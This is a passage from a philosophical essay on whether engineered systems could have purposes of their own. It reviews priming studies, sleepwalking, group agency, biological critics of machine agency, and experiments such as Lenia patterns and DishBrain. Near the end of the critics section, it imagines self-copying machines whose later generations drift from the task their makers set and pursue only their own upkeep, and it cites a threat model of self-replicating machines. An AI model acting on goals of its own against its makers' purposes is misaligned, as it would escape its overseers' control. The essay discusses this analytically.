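Psychologists once seemed to have shown that people can pursue goals without being aware of them. In 2001 John Bargh and colleagues gave volunteers a word-search puzzle. For some, it contained words about achievement, such as "win" and "strive", and for others, neutral words such as "carpet" and "hat". The first group then found more words than the second in later puzzles. The researchers concluded that the achievement words had activated a goal of performing well, without the volunteers noticing.

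In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects* (2013), Harris, Coburn and colleagues repeated the experiment with experimenters who did not know which words each student had seen. Among 98 students, those who had seen the achievement words found an average of 17.8 words out of 30, while the others found 19.4. The difference was in the opposite direction to the original result and small enough to be due to chance. The original researchers had reported a stronger effect after a five-minute delay, but a second experiment with 66 people and that delay also found no effect. FORRT's *The automated will*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the study.

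A better-known finding from Bargh's group has also been hard to replicate. In 1996 they reported that people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. In *Behavioral Priming* (2012), Doyen, Klein and colleagues timed the walkers automatically, and the effect disappeared. It came back in a second experiment, but only when the experimenters expected it. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), later preregistered studies, in which researchers commit to their methods in advance, have largely failed to reproduce such effects, and most theorists have given up this line of research.

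Even a successful replication would have given step 6 little support. The volunteers were awake and knew they were looking for words, so the achievement words at most made them try harder at something they were already doing consciously. Everyday cases have the same weakness. A driver talking to a passenger may change gear without noticing, but the driver is conscious and wants to get somewhere. Freeman thought intentional acts did not require awareness, but an animal can have experiences without being aware of what it is trying to do.

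### Sleepwalkers and zombies

Sleepwalkers look like a better test, because they may not be conscious at all. Most do simple things, such as walking to the toilet and back, but a few have driven long distances or written short, garbled emails. Lumer (2019), in *Unconscious Motives and Actions*, describes a brain scan taken during one patient's episode, which showed that large areas of the frontal and parietal cortex had become inactive. He calls what sleepwalkers decide to do "unconsciously intentional", because a very simple comparison of options causes the behaviour. But he denies that it is action in the full sense, because the conscious self does not control it and the person's other values do not influence it.

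Lumer assumes that sleepwalkers are unaware of what they are doing, but they may have experiences that they later forget. According to *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, researchers largely dismissed reports of dreamlike experiences in the 1960s, when recordings showed that sleepwalking began in a stage of sleep they considered almost dreamless. In *Non-REM parasomnias*, a review of sleepwalking and related conditions, Longe, Omodan and colleagues (2022) found 16 studies that reported dreams or similar thoughts. *High-density EEG signature of NREM sleep parasomnia episodes* describes 79 episodes in 20 patients, who reported an experience after 56 per cent of sleep-talking episodes. This figure is poor evidence about a sleepwalker who drives a car, because sleep-talkers hardly move.

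Sleepwalkers are also conscious for much of the day. Fodor and Lepore say that, as far as anyone knows, every creature to which cognitive scientists attribute unconscious thoughts is conscious at least from time to time. A defender of the moderate view can therefore say that a sleepwalker's goals get their content from waking life, so a clean test would need a system that had never had an experience.

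Philosophers imagine such a system as a zombie, a creature physically identical to a person that behaves the same way but has no experiences. Suppose the woman who plans to visit Lisbon has a zombie double. In October it settles on going in May. It turns down a course that would clash with the trip, saves money for the ticket and takes a train when the airline cancels its flight. It does everything that Bratman thought an intention makes people do.

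On the strong version of the phenomenal view, the zombie does not intend to go anywhere, because none of its states is about Lisbon. Kriegel might allow it a derived intention if an ideal interpreter would ascribe one to it. Fodor and Lepore find it plausible that a creature that could never have conscious states could not have intentional ones either. But they add that neither Searle nor the cognitive scientists he criticises have explained why.

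The zombie example cannot settle whether having a purpose requires a personal perspective. If experience depends on the physical organisation of the brain, as a melody depends on its notes, an exact physical double of the woman would have experience too. The example is still useful because we can list everything she does to reach Lisbon without mentioning how any of it feels. Anyone who says the zombie has no purpose therefore has to explain what experience would add. One answer is that nothing is good or bad for the zombie, so arriving doesn't matter to it.

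### For whom success is better

When a thermostat fails to heat a room, the people in the room are worse off, but the thermostat isn't. This suggests an argument that purposes require a perspective, in the sense that things matter to the system. A failure must be worse than success for somebody or something. If it is worse only for the users, the purpose belongs to them. So a system has a purpose of its own only if its success is better for that system.

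A purpose does not have to benefit whoever has it. If someone leaves money to a hospital in their will, the purpose is theirs even though they will not be alive to benefit from it. More plausibly, some things must be better than others for a system before it can have any purposes of its own. Once it has some, it can adopt others that do not benefit it.

A houseplant is better off with water than without it, so "better for" need not refer to feelings. In *Self-Concern Across Scales*, Sims (2022) tries to explain this without assuming a conscious subject. He defines self-concern as a system's tendency to respond to disturbances by bringing about states in which it can keep maintaining itself. The system has to measure its own condition and compare it with the condition it needs to be in. Sims regards this as a form of self-reference that involves no self-awareness, beliefs or desires. It belongs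 to the processes that make up the body rather than to the person as a whole.

Sims imagines a machine that does its designers' task well, recognising threatening dogs 99 per cent of the time, but does nothing to avoid being bitten itself. He follows the philosopher Hans Jonas in tracing a living thing's concern for itself, which the machine lacks, to metabolism, because an organism constantly loses material and has to replace it from its surroundings.

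In *Biological Agency: Its Subjective Foundations and a Large-Scale Taxonomy* (2016), the psychologists Adelina Brizio and Maurizio Tirassa think we can understand agency only from the agent's own point of view, which they base on conscious experience. They point out that radiation may kill an organism that has no way of responding to it. The radiation harms the organism but is not part of the world as the organism encounters it. This distinction is real, but Sims can make it without appealing to experience, since a system can show concern only about conditions it measures.

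Self-concern therefore plausibly explains why finding sugar is better for a bacterium than missing it. It works less well for people because, as Sims acknowledges, the body's concern and the person's can differ. In old age, the body gradually loses its ability to restore the conditions it needs, while the person may want to live as much as ever. A hunger striker's body keeps working to stay alive even though the striker is prepared to die. Bodily self-concern may help to explain why anything matters to the woman going to Lisbon, but it does not explain why seeing her brother matters to her.

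On the autonomy account, the regulation that gives a cell its purposes also makes sugar matter to it. An engineer who built a machine with purposes of that kind would therefore also have given it a perspective, in the sense that things would matter to it, whether or not it felt anything. So an autonomy theorist can accept step 6 if "perspective" means experience, but must reject it if the word means that things matter to the system.

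### Knowing who is acting

The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag to tell him he was making a mess. Eventually he realised that he was the shopper, and straightened the bag in his own trolley. He had known all along that somebody was spilling sugar, but his behaviour changed because he came to represent himself as the one doing it.

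Many purposeful activities don't require a personal perspective. A bacterium's receptors can affect only its own flagella, so the mechanism doesn't have to specify whose flagella they are. Even when an animal has to distinguish what it causes from what happens around it, it may not need much of a self-representation. When a male cricket sings, the nerve cells that drive its wings also send a signal that weakens its response to its own chirps, which helps it keep hearing other sounds. The extra variable in Fujihira and Taga's model of the baby and the mobile does a similar job by tracking whether the mobile moves when the limb does, and neither the cricket nor the model needs to think of itself as the cause.

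Schlicht goes further and argues that an organism can be directed at something without representing it, but he thinks it needs representations to be directed at things that don't exist. The bacterium's sugar is already in the water, but in October the woman's visit to Lisbon has not happened yet. She has to represent the visit, and represent herself as the person who will make it, because she would do different things if the plan were for her sister to go.

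Tracking its own effects therefore seems to be enough for a system to have some purposes, but long-term plans require it to represent itself. This requirement may not matter much for the argument about machines. A robot vacuum cleaner already represents its own position, so an engineer could probably build in more self-representation if a machine needed it to plan.

### Companies and states

A company can describe its own history, finances and plans in detail, but most people assume it has no experiences apart from those of its members. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel challenges this, arguing that if consciousness is physical, the United States is probably conscious. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some companies, states and other groups are agents and can have aims their members do not share.

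They base part of their argument on a problem with voting. Suppose the three directors of a delivery company agree that it should buy electric vans if the vans have enough range and the company can afford them, and otherwise should not. They then vote on each question.

| | Do the vans have enough range? | Can the company afford them? | Should it buy them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
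| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. If the company lets the first two votes decide the third, it is committed to buying vans that two of its three directors don't want. With a third condition, such as having somewhere to charge the vans, the same rule can commit the company to a purchase that every director opposes. This happens when each director rejects a different condition and accepts the other two, so that every condition has a majority.

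List and Pettit think a group needs some procedure of this kind to keep its judgments consistent over time. The result can guide what the company does. A manager draws up a timetable, drivers learn to use the new vans, and a late delivery counts as a setback, although most of the directors voted against buying the vans.

Critics may object that the company has only borrowed this aim from its members, since the directors chose the procedure and are willing to abide by it, and people have to sign the order. The voting example shows that the company did not simply copy the aim from a majority of its directors, as a thermostat takes its setting from whoever turns the dial, but the aim could still derive from them. If two friends toss a coin to choose a restaurant, they may end up at one that neither would have picked, yet the purpose of eating there is theirs. Ben and Carla may likewise want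 the company to follow its rules more than they want to avoid buying the vans.

Groups have a better claim to their aims when those aims outlast the people who adopted them. A company may pursue a policy after all the directors who voted for it have left, and a state may honour a treaty that every current minister opposed. These aims belong to the group to some extent, by the standard that distinguished the violinist's wish to play well from the thermostat's setting. But they still depend on people who care about their wages, duties or colleagues, and the company would stop pursuing its policy if nobody in it cared about anything.

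Groups cannot show that purposes are possible without experience, because a defender of the moderate phenomenal view can say that a company's aims get their content from the conscious thoughts of its directors and staff. If those aims still belong to the company, a system can have purposes without having experiences of its own, as long as some of its parts have experiences. This is little help in building a system with purposes from transistors, which have no experiences.

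### The embryo

A fertilised egg has no nerve cells and presumably feels nothing, yet it can develop into an adult who plans a trip, even though nobody adds a point of view during its development.

This supports the weaker reading of step 6, that a system can start without a perspective. It doesn't support the stronger reading, that a system can have purposes and never gain a perspective, because by the time a child tries to get a glass of water, she can also feel thirsty. The embryo could support the stronger reading only if it passed through a stage when it had purposes of its own but no perspective, and even that would not show that such a stage could last.

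Some movements in the womb may have a purpose without a personal perspective. In 2010 Umberto Castiello and colleagues reported on five pairs of twins they had filmed by ultrasound at 14 and 18 weeks of pregnancy. The fetuses moved their hands differently when reaching towards their twin than when touching the wall of the womb. The researchers took this as evidence that the movements were aimed. Many scientists think experience is impossible until connections form between the thalamus and the cortex, at around 24 weeks. If both claims are right, aimed movement comes before experience. But five pairs is a very small sample, and a fetus might move more gently towards its twin because of what it had touched before, without having the twin as its goal.

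If having a perspective means that things matter to the system, the embryo does not support even the weaker reading. A fertilised egg is already alive. It takes in what it needs and regulates its own condition, so by Sims's definition it has self-concern from the beginning. Transistors have none, so a machine built from them would have to acquire a kind of perspective that the embryo always had.

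## Arguments that a machine's purposes are always borrowed

A fertilised egg is already alive, so its development into a person doesn't show that an engineer could build something with purposes from parts that have never been alive. Step 5 of the argument is that an engineered system could have the relevant organisation. Several biologists and philosophers reply that a machine's purposes will still belong to the people who build or use it. Some of their reasons apply only to computers that run programs, while others would apply to anything people could make.

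### Where the goal came from

In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?*, the biologists Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) consider it unlikely that a machine could develop even the minimal agency of a bacterium. They think that when a machine seems to be an agent, we are seeing the agency of its makers.

1. People design a machine and decide what counts as success for it.
2. If somebody else decides what counts as success for a system, its purpose is derived.
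3. So a machine's purposes are derived.

The argument works for a thermostat. But if premise 2 covers every purpose with an outside origin, most human purposes are derived too. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) also deny that machines are agents, yet in *Naturalizing relevance realization* they attribute even a bacterium's ability to tell good from bad to trial and error among its ancestors.

Soto and Sonnenschein could reply that evolution has no purposes to lend, whereas an engineer does. This difference is real, but it isn't enough to show that a machine's purposes are always borrowed. Shepherds deliberately bred border collies to herd sheep, but a collie that tries to round up children in a park is not doing so for a shepherd. Its eagerness to herd is its own, although it exists because somebody wanted sheep herded.

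It matters more who sets the standard now. Soto and Sonnenschein themselves ask whether a machine or its creator would evaluate the machine's success. A collie still wants to herd after its owner calls it off, whereas a thermostat stops working towards its old setting once someone changes it. Premise 1 would not describe a machine that kept correcting its failures by a standard its makers could not replace just by choosing another.

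Soto and Sonnenschein have two further arguments that do not depend on designers. One is that organisms come from earlier organisms, whereas a flame can start wherever the conditions are right. If purposes required descent from an organism, no machine could have them, but neither could the first cells. If the first cells instead acquired a history by reproducing, machines that reproduced could acquire one too.

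The other argument is about materials. A hammer works whether its head is steel or stone, but Soto and Sonnenschein think we can't separate what living things do from the molecules that do it. They suggest that agency is therefore inseparable from its natural material. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that every agent found in nature so far is made of such material. Some functions survive a change of material. For example, a carbon heart valve can replace a natural one and still stop blood from flowing backwards. A whole cell may be different because its molecules make one another, which the parts of a carbon valve don't do. In that case self-production is what matters, and the material matters only if no other material could produce itself.

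### Having to keep oneself going

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, makes self-production the centre of his case.

1. A system has goals of its own only if it continually produces itself and will perish if it stops.
2. A program does not produce itself or do any work to stay in existence. Someone can erase it and load it again from a copy, and it will run as before.
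3. So a program has no goals of its own.

Premise 2 is based on how computers work. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine with a reading head that moves along a tape of symbols. A table of rules determines what the head writes and where it goes next. Ordinary computers are practical versions of this machine. The same computer can play chess and work out salaries because neither program has to build the computer.

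A cell's DNA codes for enzymes, some of which read the DNA. These enzymes must first fold into the right shape, and their folding depends on conditions that the whole cell maintains. It is as if the symbols on Turing's tape helped to build the head that reads them. Jaeger concludes that cells have no division between software and hardware.

This is a clear difference between a cell and a computer, but it does not separate cells from everything an engineer could make. Jaeger uses "machine" in a technical sense, to mean a system equivalent to a Turing machine. He thinks putting a program in a robot would not help, because someone else would have to supply the sensors and motors. A system that built its own would need a new kind of computer and more adaptable materials, and he doubts anyone will develop these soon. But he predicts that if people ever create artificial general intelligence, it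 will come from a biological laboratory. A living artefact would meet premise 1, so his argument does not settle step 5 for that case.

He also allows that a program can imitate self-production. The mathematician John von Neumann designed a pattern that copies itself on a grid of squares that change state by fixed rules. Unlike a cell, such a pattern does no work to stay in existence, though it may seem to be similarly at risk because it could fail to copy itself and disappear. The computer running it uses electricity to update every square, including those that contain no pattern.

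Premise 1 is weaker than it looks. Fertility clinics freeze human embryos for years, and a frozen embryo does nothing to keep itself going. It can still become a child with purposes, so surviving in storage doesn't rule out having purposes later. Jaeger can reply that the embryo must work to stay alive once it has thawed. Even so, being at risk is not enough to give something a purpose. A bomb-disposal robot may be blown up at any moment, but the danger gives it no purpose unless it affects what the robot does.

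The hunger striker is also a problem for premise 1, as it is for other theories that tie goals to survival. To exclude every machine that depends on people for its upkeep, Jaeger would need to show that a system that gets its energy and repairs from others cannot have goals.

### Deciding what is relevant

Jaeger and colleagues think that every organism can pick out what is relevant without being given a list of things that might matter, and that no computer can do this. For example, when an airline cancels the flight a woman was taking to Lisbon to visit her brother, she thinks about trains and ignores the colour of the departure board.

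1. Before an organism can solve a problem, it has to pick out what is relevant.
2. No formal procedure can completely capture how it does this.
3. A computer can only follow formal procedures.
4. So a computer cannot pick out what is relevant as an organism does.

Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons for premise 2. A situation has endless features that might matter, and no common property defines the relevant ones. A procedure for narrowing the search would also need another procedure to determine where to look, and so on without end. They compare this with Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system rich enough for basic arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved.

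Even if premise 2 is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because "completely" sets a standard that organisms don't meet either. Gödel's theorem does not prevent a calculator from adding. Similarly, nobody can list everything that might ruin a journey, but the woman can get to Lisbon without the list. Jaeger and colleagues say that organisms settle for what works well enough and that no choice is ever optimal, so a machine would also need only to do well enough.

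They describe their case as an incompleteness argument and accept that programs can mimic the process in part. If they are right, any program will miss some of what an organism could do. But it doesn't follow that the program lacks purposes, unless purposes depend on the part it misses.

The argument about an endless series of procedures has a similar weakness. If every decision about where to look required an earlier decision, the woman could never start looking either. Something other than a decision must end the series. In a bacterium, inherited reactions do this, and Jaeger and colleagues describe them as evolved habits with very little flexibility. But an engineer could build fixed reactions into a machine. If such reactions let a bacterium pick out what is relevant, we need a reason why they couldn't do the same for the machine. If they don't, then some organisms lack the ability that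 Jaeger and colleagues credit to all of them.

Their reason is that sugar matters to the bacterium, which will die without food, while nothing matters to the machine. They say that a system that doesn't want anything can't find anything relevant to itself. This may be true, but it makes relevance depend on having goals. We would then have to know whether a machine has goals before we could say whether anything is relevant to it, so relevance provides no separate reason to deny that it has them, and the case against machines again rests on self-production.

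### Harnessing chance

Noble and Noble (2025), in *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, think living things differ from machines in how they use chance. An agent's choices, on their view, are neither fixed in advance nor purely random. Organisms, at levels from the channels in a nerve cell's membrane up to social life, let chance produce possibilities and then select the ones that suit them. A program either follows a fixed course or contains randomness that people have put there, so the Nobles conclude that it is a tool and not an agent.

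Their main example is the immune system. When an unfamiliar germ enters the body, some immune cells start mutating a small part of their antibody-coding DNA much faster than usual. Most of the new antibodies are no improvement, but the cells whose antibodies bind the germ well multiply.

A program can follow the same steps. Suppose it has to match a target of 20 ones and zeros and starts with ten of them wrong. At each step it flips one position at random, and keeps the change only if the match improves. While ten positions are wrong, half of all flips help, so the first improvement takes two steps on average. When only one is wrong, the last improvement takes 20. The average total is

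20 × (1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 59 steps

A program that guessed all 20 positions afresh each time would need about a million attempts on average, so harnessed chance is far more effective than chance alone, as the Nobles say. But the program that harnesses chance would do about as well with a fixed list of numbers that only looked random. The target, not the randomness, determines whether a flip is an improvement or a mistake. A programmer chose this target, whereas gripping a germ helps to keep the animal alive. That difference may well determine whose purpose it is, but it does not depend on chance.

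Noble and Noble anticipate the suggestion that engineers could add a source of randomness to a machine. They reply that people would have put it there, whereas an organism develops its own. Here they return to the argument from origin, but an immune cell did not invent its way of mutating either. They also say that a machine would have to harness chance at many levels, but do not explain why one level would not be enough. Jaeger and colleagues agree with them about present machines but deny that basic agency depends mainly on randomness.

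Chance is more relevant to the question in the Nobles' title, whether a machine could be responsible for what it does. They want it to be possible for an agent to choose differently if the same events ran again. A purpose does not require this. In one of their examples, John always stops at red lights, so he is easy to predict, but he still stops on purpose. They add that he might eventually drive on if he decided the light was broken. He would then be responding to a reason, which need not involve any random event in his brain.

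### The man in the room

In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back other characters, which the people outside read as sensible answers.

1. A computer running a program handles symbols according to rules about their form.
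2. The man does this too, and does not understand Chinese.
3. So running a program is not enough for understanding.

Critics of Searle's Chinese room argument reply that the man is only one part of the system. No neuron understands Chinese either, and inferring that the whole room is ignorant because the man is would be a fallacy of composition. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and leave the room. He would then be the whole system and still not understand a word of Chinese. His critics have to say that the man would contain something that understands Chinese although he does not, which is possible but hard to believe.

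Searle's argument is about understanding, and so about intentionality, but it shows less about purposes. Suppose the notes that come into the room carry temperatures, and the numbers the man passes out control a boiler. He has no idea what they mean, but the building stays at 20 degrees, and a cold building would be a failure. There is still a purpose despite the man's ignorance. His ignorance doesn't settle whose purpose it is, though here it obviously belongs to whoever wrote the rules.

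Searle also observed that nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to make them wet. But a simulation of adding two numbers does add them. Autonomy theorists have reason to treat purposes as being like the storm, because the membrane of a simulated cell holds nothing in. Someone who defines a goal by a pattern of behaviour will treat purposes as being like the addition. On that view, a program that steers a real vehicle round an obstacle is actually steering it, even if the same program in a video game would only simulate steering.

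Searle accepted that a mind could be artificial. Asked whether a machine could think, he wrote that "We are precisely such machines", in a passage reproduced at the start of *Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis on whether artificial organisms could be moral agents. Atlan called a similar answer trivial, but Searle added that an artefact with a nervous system sufficiently like ours could think too. He was attacking the idea that anything running the right program would think.

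### Consciousness and computation

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness may depend on being alive. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. His case against conscious computers is that brains do things that are not computation in Turing's sense, and that consciousness may depend on those things. If it does, a computer could carry out every computation a brain performs and still have no experience.

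Timing is one of Seth's examples. A computation depends on the order of its steps and not on how long they take, so a program that stops for an hour in the middle will still give the right answer. What a brain does depends on exactly when its cells are active. Electric fields and chemicals that drift between cells may matter too. A computer can simulate all of these, but usually only approximately. Seth does not claim that a conscious artefact is impossible, and he accepts that life need not be based on carbon.

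None of this shows that a machine's purposes are borrowed. Seth distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He says a system could, in principle, behave intelligently without any experience. His definition does not specify whose goals they are. A critic who wants to use his view against step 5 must also argue that having a purpose of one's own requires experience.

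The point about timing also applies less clearly to robots than to programs. A robot that catches a ball has to close its hand at the right moment, so the robot as a whole can depend on timing even if the program inside it could run at any speed. Jaeger concedes that Turing's machines have no clock, and that many systems that compute in real time are therefore not strictly Turing machines, but he says this does not affect his argument.

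### Kelso's robot

Kelso argues that a robot running his model of the baby and the mobile would not be an agent, because agency depends on being alive and on being a distinct self. Robots are not alive and have no first-person experience, he says, so they could reproduce the baby's behaviour but only mimic its moment of discovery.

Nothing in the model supports this answer. None of its variables represents life or experience, and a motorised leg with the same settings would speed up just as the simulated baby's leg does. Kelso says the baby's kicking levels off because kicking faster would be physically impossible or waste energy, but motors also have limits.

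He therefore has to choose whether the transition from spontaneous to sustained kicking is enough for agency. If it is, a robot that goes through it is an agent. If life and experience are needed as well, the transition is only part of the explanation, and the model does not specify what turns the transition into a realisation.

Kelso could fairly reply that a model can leave out something essential to what it describes. Equations for the heart's rhythm may leave out blood, though no heart would beat for long without it. But physiologists can explain what blood does for the heart, and Kelso would likewise have to explain what being alive does for the baby's discovery. He could point to the baby's interest in the mobile, which his model assumes. An autonomy theorist might trace that interest to the needs of a living body. This would be a reason to exclude the robot, but it would come from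 autonomy theory and not from the dynamics of kicking.

### A machine that feeds itself

*Modelling the Threat from AI* (Hossaini, 2025) starts from much the same biology as these critics but reaches the opposite conclusion. Soto and Sonnenschein, and the Nobles, wrote their papers in reply to it.

1. Living things are agents because they gather energy, maintain themselves and reproduce.
2. They did this long before any of them were intelligent, as bacteria still do.
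3. Machines could come to do it too, by design or by accident.
4. So machines could become agents without being highly intelligent.

Premise 3 needs the most support. Hossaini describes a crude robot from 1998 whose simple neural network learned to avoid obstacles and identify objects. Its poor vision and limited movement helped by simplifying the problem. This shows that a body can do some of what we might expect a plan to do. But the robot did not feed or rebuild itself, and Hossaini admits that we have no framework for judging whether machines could evolve as living things have.

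He also treats seeking energy from the environment as if it were the same as self-production. A solar-powered calculator takes energy from its surroundings but makes none of its own parts. It is also unclear whether every machine he fears would be an agent. He says that a robot able to make its own replacements could spread like smallpox. Smallpox is a virus, and he thinks viruses are inert outside the cells they infect. A machine could therefore copy itself and do great harm without meeting his definition of an agent.

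Suppose engineers built a machine that found its own fuel, replaced its worn parts, made slightly varied copies of itself and changed its behaviour when fuel or spare parts ran low. It would come close to meeting the autonomy theorists' conditions, and after many generations its parts could also have functions in Millikan's sense. We can use this example to separate objections that apply only to present computers from those that apply to any machine.

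| Objection to a computer running a program | Would it still apply to the self-building machine? |
|---|---|
| Its makers gave it its goals | Only if an outside origin makes a purpose derived |
| It has no living ancestors | Yes |
| It does not consist of the materials of life | Yes, unless engineers used those materials |
| It does not produce itself | No |
| It cannot pick out what is relevant | Not if its behaviour comes from more than a program |
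| It does not harness chance at many levels | Not necessarily |
| Following rules is not understanding | Not if it does more than follow rules |
| It is not alive and has no experience | It might count as alive, but could still lack experience |

The objections from origin, ancestry and materials would exclude almost any machine, but they are the weakest. They rely on features that the collie shares with machines or that the first cells lacked, or on the fact that nature has used only certain materials so far. If purposes require experience, the objection from experience would exclude any machine without it, however well the machine maintained itself. Self-production is a better reason to distinguish a bacterium from a computer, but an engineer could in principle answer this objection by building something that produces itself. The critics mostly do not rule this out. Soto and Sonnenschein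 call machine agency unlikely, and the Nobles say that copying the way organisms harness chance would be difficult but "not impossible".

A self-building machine with a purpose of its own might not serve the purpose its maker intended. On the autonomy account, if the machine started out as a vacuum cleaner, its own purpose would be to keep itself going, and it would clean floors only as long as cleaning brought it fuel or spare parts. If some of its copies could get fuel without cleaning, they would have more time to make copies of themselves, and later generations might not clean at all.

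## What engineered systems have shown

The self-building machine is imaginary, but researchers have built systems with some of its abilities. Some form patterns that nobody designed, some keep themselves intact, and some find their own ways of reaching a goal. Whose purpose a system serves depends on where its standard of success comes from, not on whether it has these abilities.

### Ants that rebuild a wall

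Ants of the species *Camponotus barbaricus* build barriers out of pine needles. *From simple rules to quasi intentionality* (Sarosiek, 2025) reports that they start before anything threatens them, and that if someone removes part of a barrier, they often begin by rebuilding the sections that had been stable. Each ant responds to the needles nearby, including those other ants have dropped, without having a plan of the barrier. Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy. Paths across lawns form in a similar way, because people tend to walk where others have already worn down the grass.

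Sarosiek simulated the process with a colony that starts with ten ants on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. An ant cannot detect anything more than three cells away. As it wanders in search of food, it picks up a needle that it meets with probability

0.3 × e^(−0.1d)

where d is the distance to the nest entrance. This is 30 per cent at the entrance and about 11 per cent ten cells away. An ant that is carrying a needle drops it with probability

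0.1 + 0.4 × (ρ/ρmax)²

where ρ is the number of needles around the ant and ρmax is the highest such number so far in the run. The ant therefore drops its needle 10 per cent of the time on bare ground, 20 per cent of the time where needles are half as dense as the maximum, and 50 per cent of the time where they are densest. A site that keeps at least one needle for ten steps becomes 1.2 times as attractive, and the same increase follows every further ten steps. After 50 steps, it is about 2.5 times as attractive as it was. Every 500 steps, the program halves the structure across the whole grid.

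Over 300 runs, Sarosiek looked for anticipation, adaptation and retention, which she considers the core of purposeful action. To test for anticipation, she measured building activity just before each disturbance, and reports a slight forward bias that did not reach the threshold she had set. The ants have no information about when a disturbance will come, so it is hard to see what they could be anticipating. The structure also has 500 steps to grow back after each cut, which alone could raise activity shortly before the next cut.

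The way the other results were measured may explain much of them, though they look stronger. Average stability rose about ninefold between the early and late cycles. The stability score counts how many steps in a row a site has kept a needle, so it rises over time at any site that is never completely cleared. Retention, measured as the overlap between the structure before and after a disturbance, averaged 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match. But a cut that halves everything leaves many needles where they were, so the overlap might be high even if the ants did nothing. A better test would clear some sites completely and see whether the ants rebuilt those before starting new ones.

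Sarosiek calls this kind of organisation "quasi-intentionality", meaning that a system as a whole is organised purposively without a central representation or conscious intention. The term is slightly misleading, because her indicators concern purpose, not whether anything in the colony is about something else. She distinguishes the colony from a thermostat because a thermostat returns to a set value, whereas the ants restore a particular arrangement that survived earlier disturbances. That difference is real, but a worn path, which has no purpose of its own, also comes back in the same place after a gardener reseeds half of it.

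She acknowledges that the standard in her model comes from outside, since she chose what counts as stable and how much to reinforce it. Real ants may be safer behind a barrier, but in the rules she describes, it does not protect the simulated ants from anything, so losing it does them no harm. The model supports the claim that an orderly structure can form without a planner, as convection rolls already did, and adds a form of memory in the surroundings rather than in any ant.

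### Patterns that survive obstacles

In a cellular automaton, each square of a grid changes state by a fixed rule that depends on the squares around it. The best-known example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, in which small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. Gliders tend to break up when they collide with something.

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, looked for patterns that could run into obstacles and keep going. They used Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life in which a square's state can take any value within a range. A pattern in Lenia moves by growing at the front and dying away at the back, so it has to keep rebuilding itself to travel. It has no sensors and can detect an obstacle only because the obstacle deforms it.

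Rules that produce moving patterns are rare, so Hamon and colleagues automated the search. Their program chose a target position on the grid, ran the automaton and compared the result with a disc of matter at the target. It then adjusted the rule and the starting pattern to reduce the difference, and ran the automaton again. Once it could reach nearby targets, it chose more distant ones, and eventually some among randomly placed obstacles.

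Ten such searches produced 1,600 combinations of a rule and a starting pattern. Of these, 486 gave a moving pattern that held together, and 261 of those patterns survived more than 95 per cent of the obstacle tests. A random search with the same number of simulations found only 30 moving patterns, 20 of which passed the same threshold. The best patterns also held together in conditions that the search had not included. They nearly always survived on grids with up to 48 obstacles and when only a random selection of squares changed at each step, but fast-moving obstacles often destroyed them. Some attracted one another or reproduced when they shared a grid, although the search had tested each pattern alone.

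The researchers chose the targets, the measure of distance from a target and the definition of survival, which requires a pattern to remain a single object that neither vanishes nor spreads without limit. But once the search is over, the program does not steer the pattern towards a target, and the pattern would not correct its course if someone moved the disc. In this respect the search is more like breeding than direct control. If the pattern has any purpose of its own, it is to hold together rather than to reach the target.

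The pattern is a better candidate for having a purpose than the ants' barrier because its own activity maintains it. It also seems to meet two of the conditions that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set for an agent, since it stands out from its surroundings and its own processes move it. It is less clear whether it meets their condition of regulating itself by a standard. A deformed pattern may regain its shape and turn away from the obstacle, but recovery alone doesn't show self-regulation, since two wagging fingers also return to a stable rhythm after a small push. Hamon and colleagues measured survival and speed, which cannot distinguish a pattern that regulates itself from one that is merely hard to break. To tell them apart, researchers could check whether a pattern close to breaking up changes its behaviour in a way that makes survival more likely.

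The pattern also uses up no resources in maintaining itself, which was part of Jaeger's objection to von Neumann's self-copying pattern. Newer automata make self-maintenance harder. In *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025), the total amount of matter stays the same, so a pattern cannot create new material. *Information-driven evolution in energy-constrained cellular automata* (2026) adds a metabolism in which each cell uses up energy to process information, so a pattern could starve. Its energy would still be a number that the program subtracts from, which will not persuade someone who thinks a simulated storm isn't wet. But the pattern's activity would now affect the resources it depends on.

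### Neurons that play a game

Simulations leave open whether living material would make the difference. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, connected living neurons to a simplified version of Pong, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. To build the system, which they called DishBrain, they placed about a million neurons, taken from mouse embryos or grown from human stem cells, on a chip covered with electrodes. Pulses at eight electrodes varied with the ball's position. Elsewhere on the chip, neural activity in some areas moved the paddle up and activity in others moved it down.

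After a hit, the electrodes gave the whole culture a brief, regular stimulus. After a miss, they gave it four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues based this feedback on the free energy principle, which implies that neurons should change their activity to avoid input they cannot predict.

The experiment compared the first five minutes of play with the following fifteen, over 399 sessions. Only the living cultures that received information about the ball improved. Chips without cells, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving any signals, and a computer that moved it at random did not. The human cultures began by playing worse than most of the controls, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start, but they ended with longer rallies than any control group.

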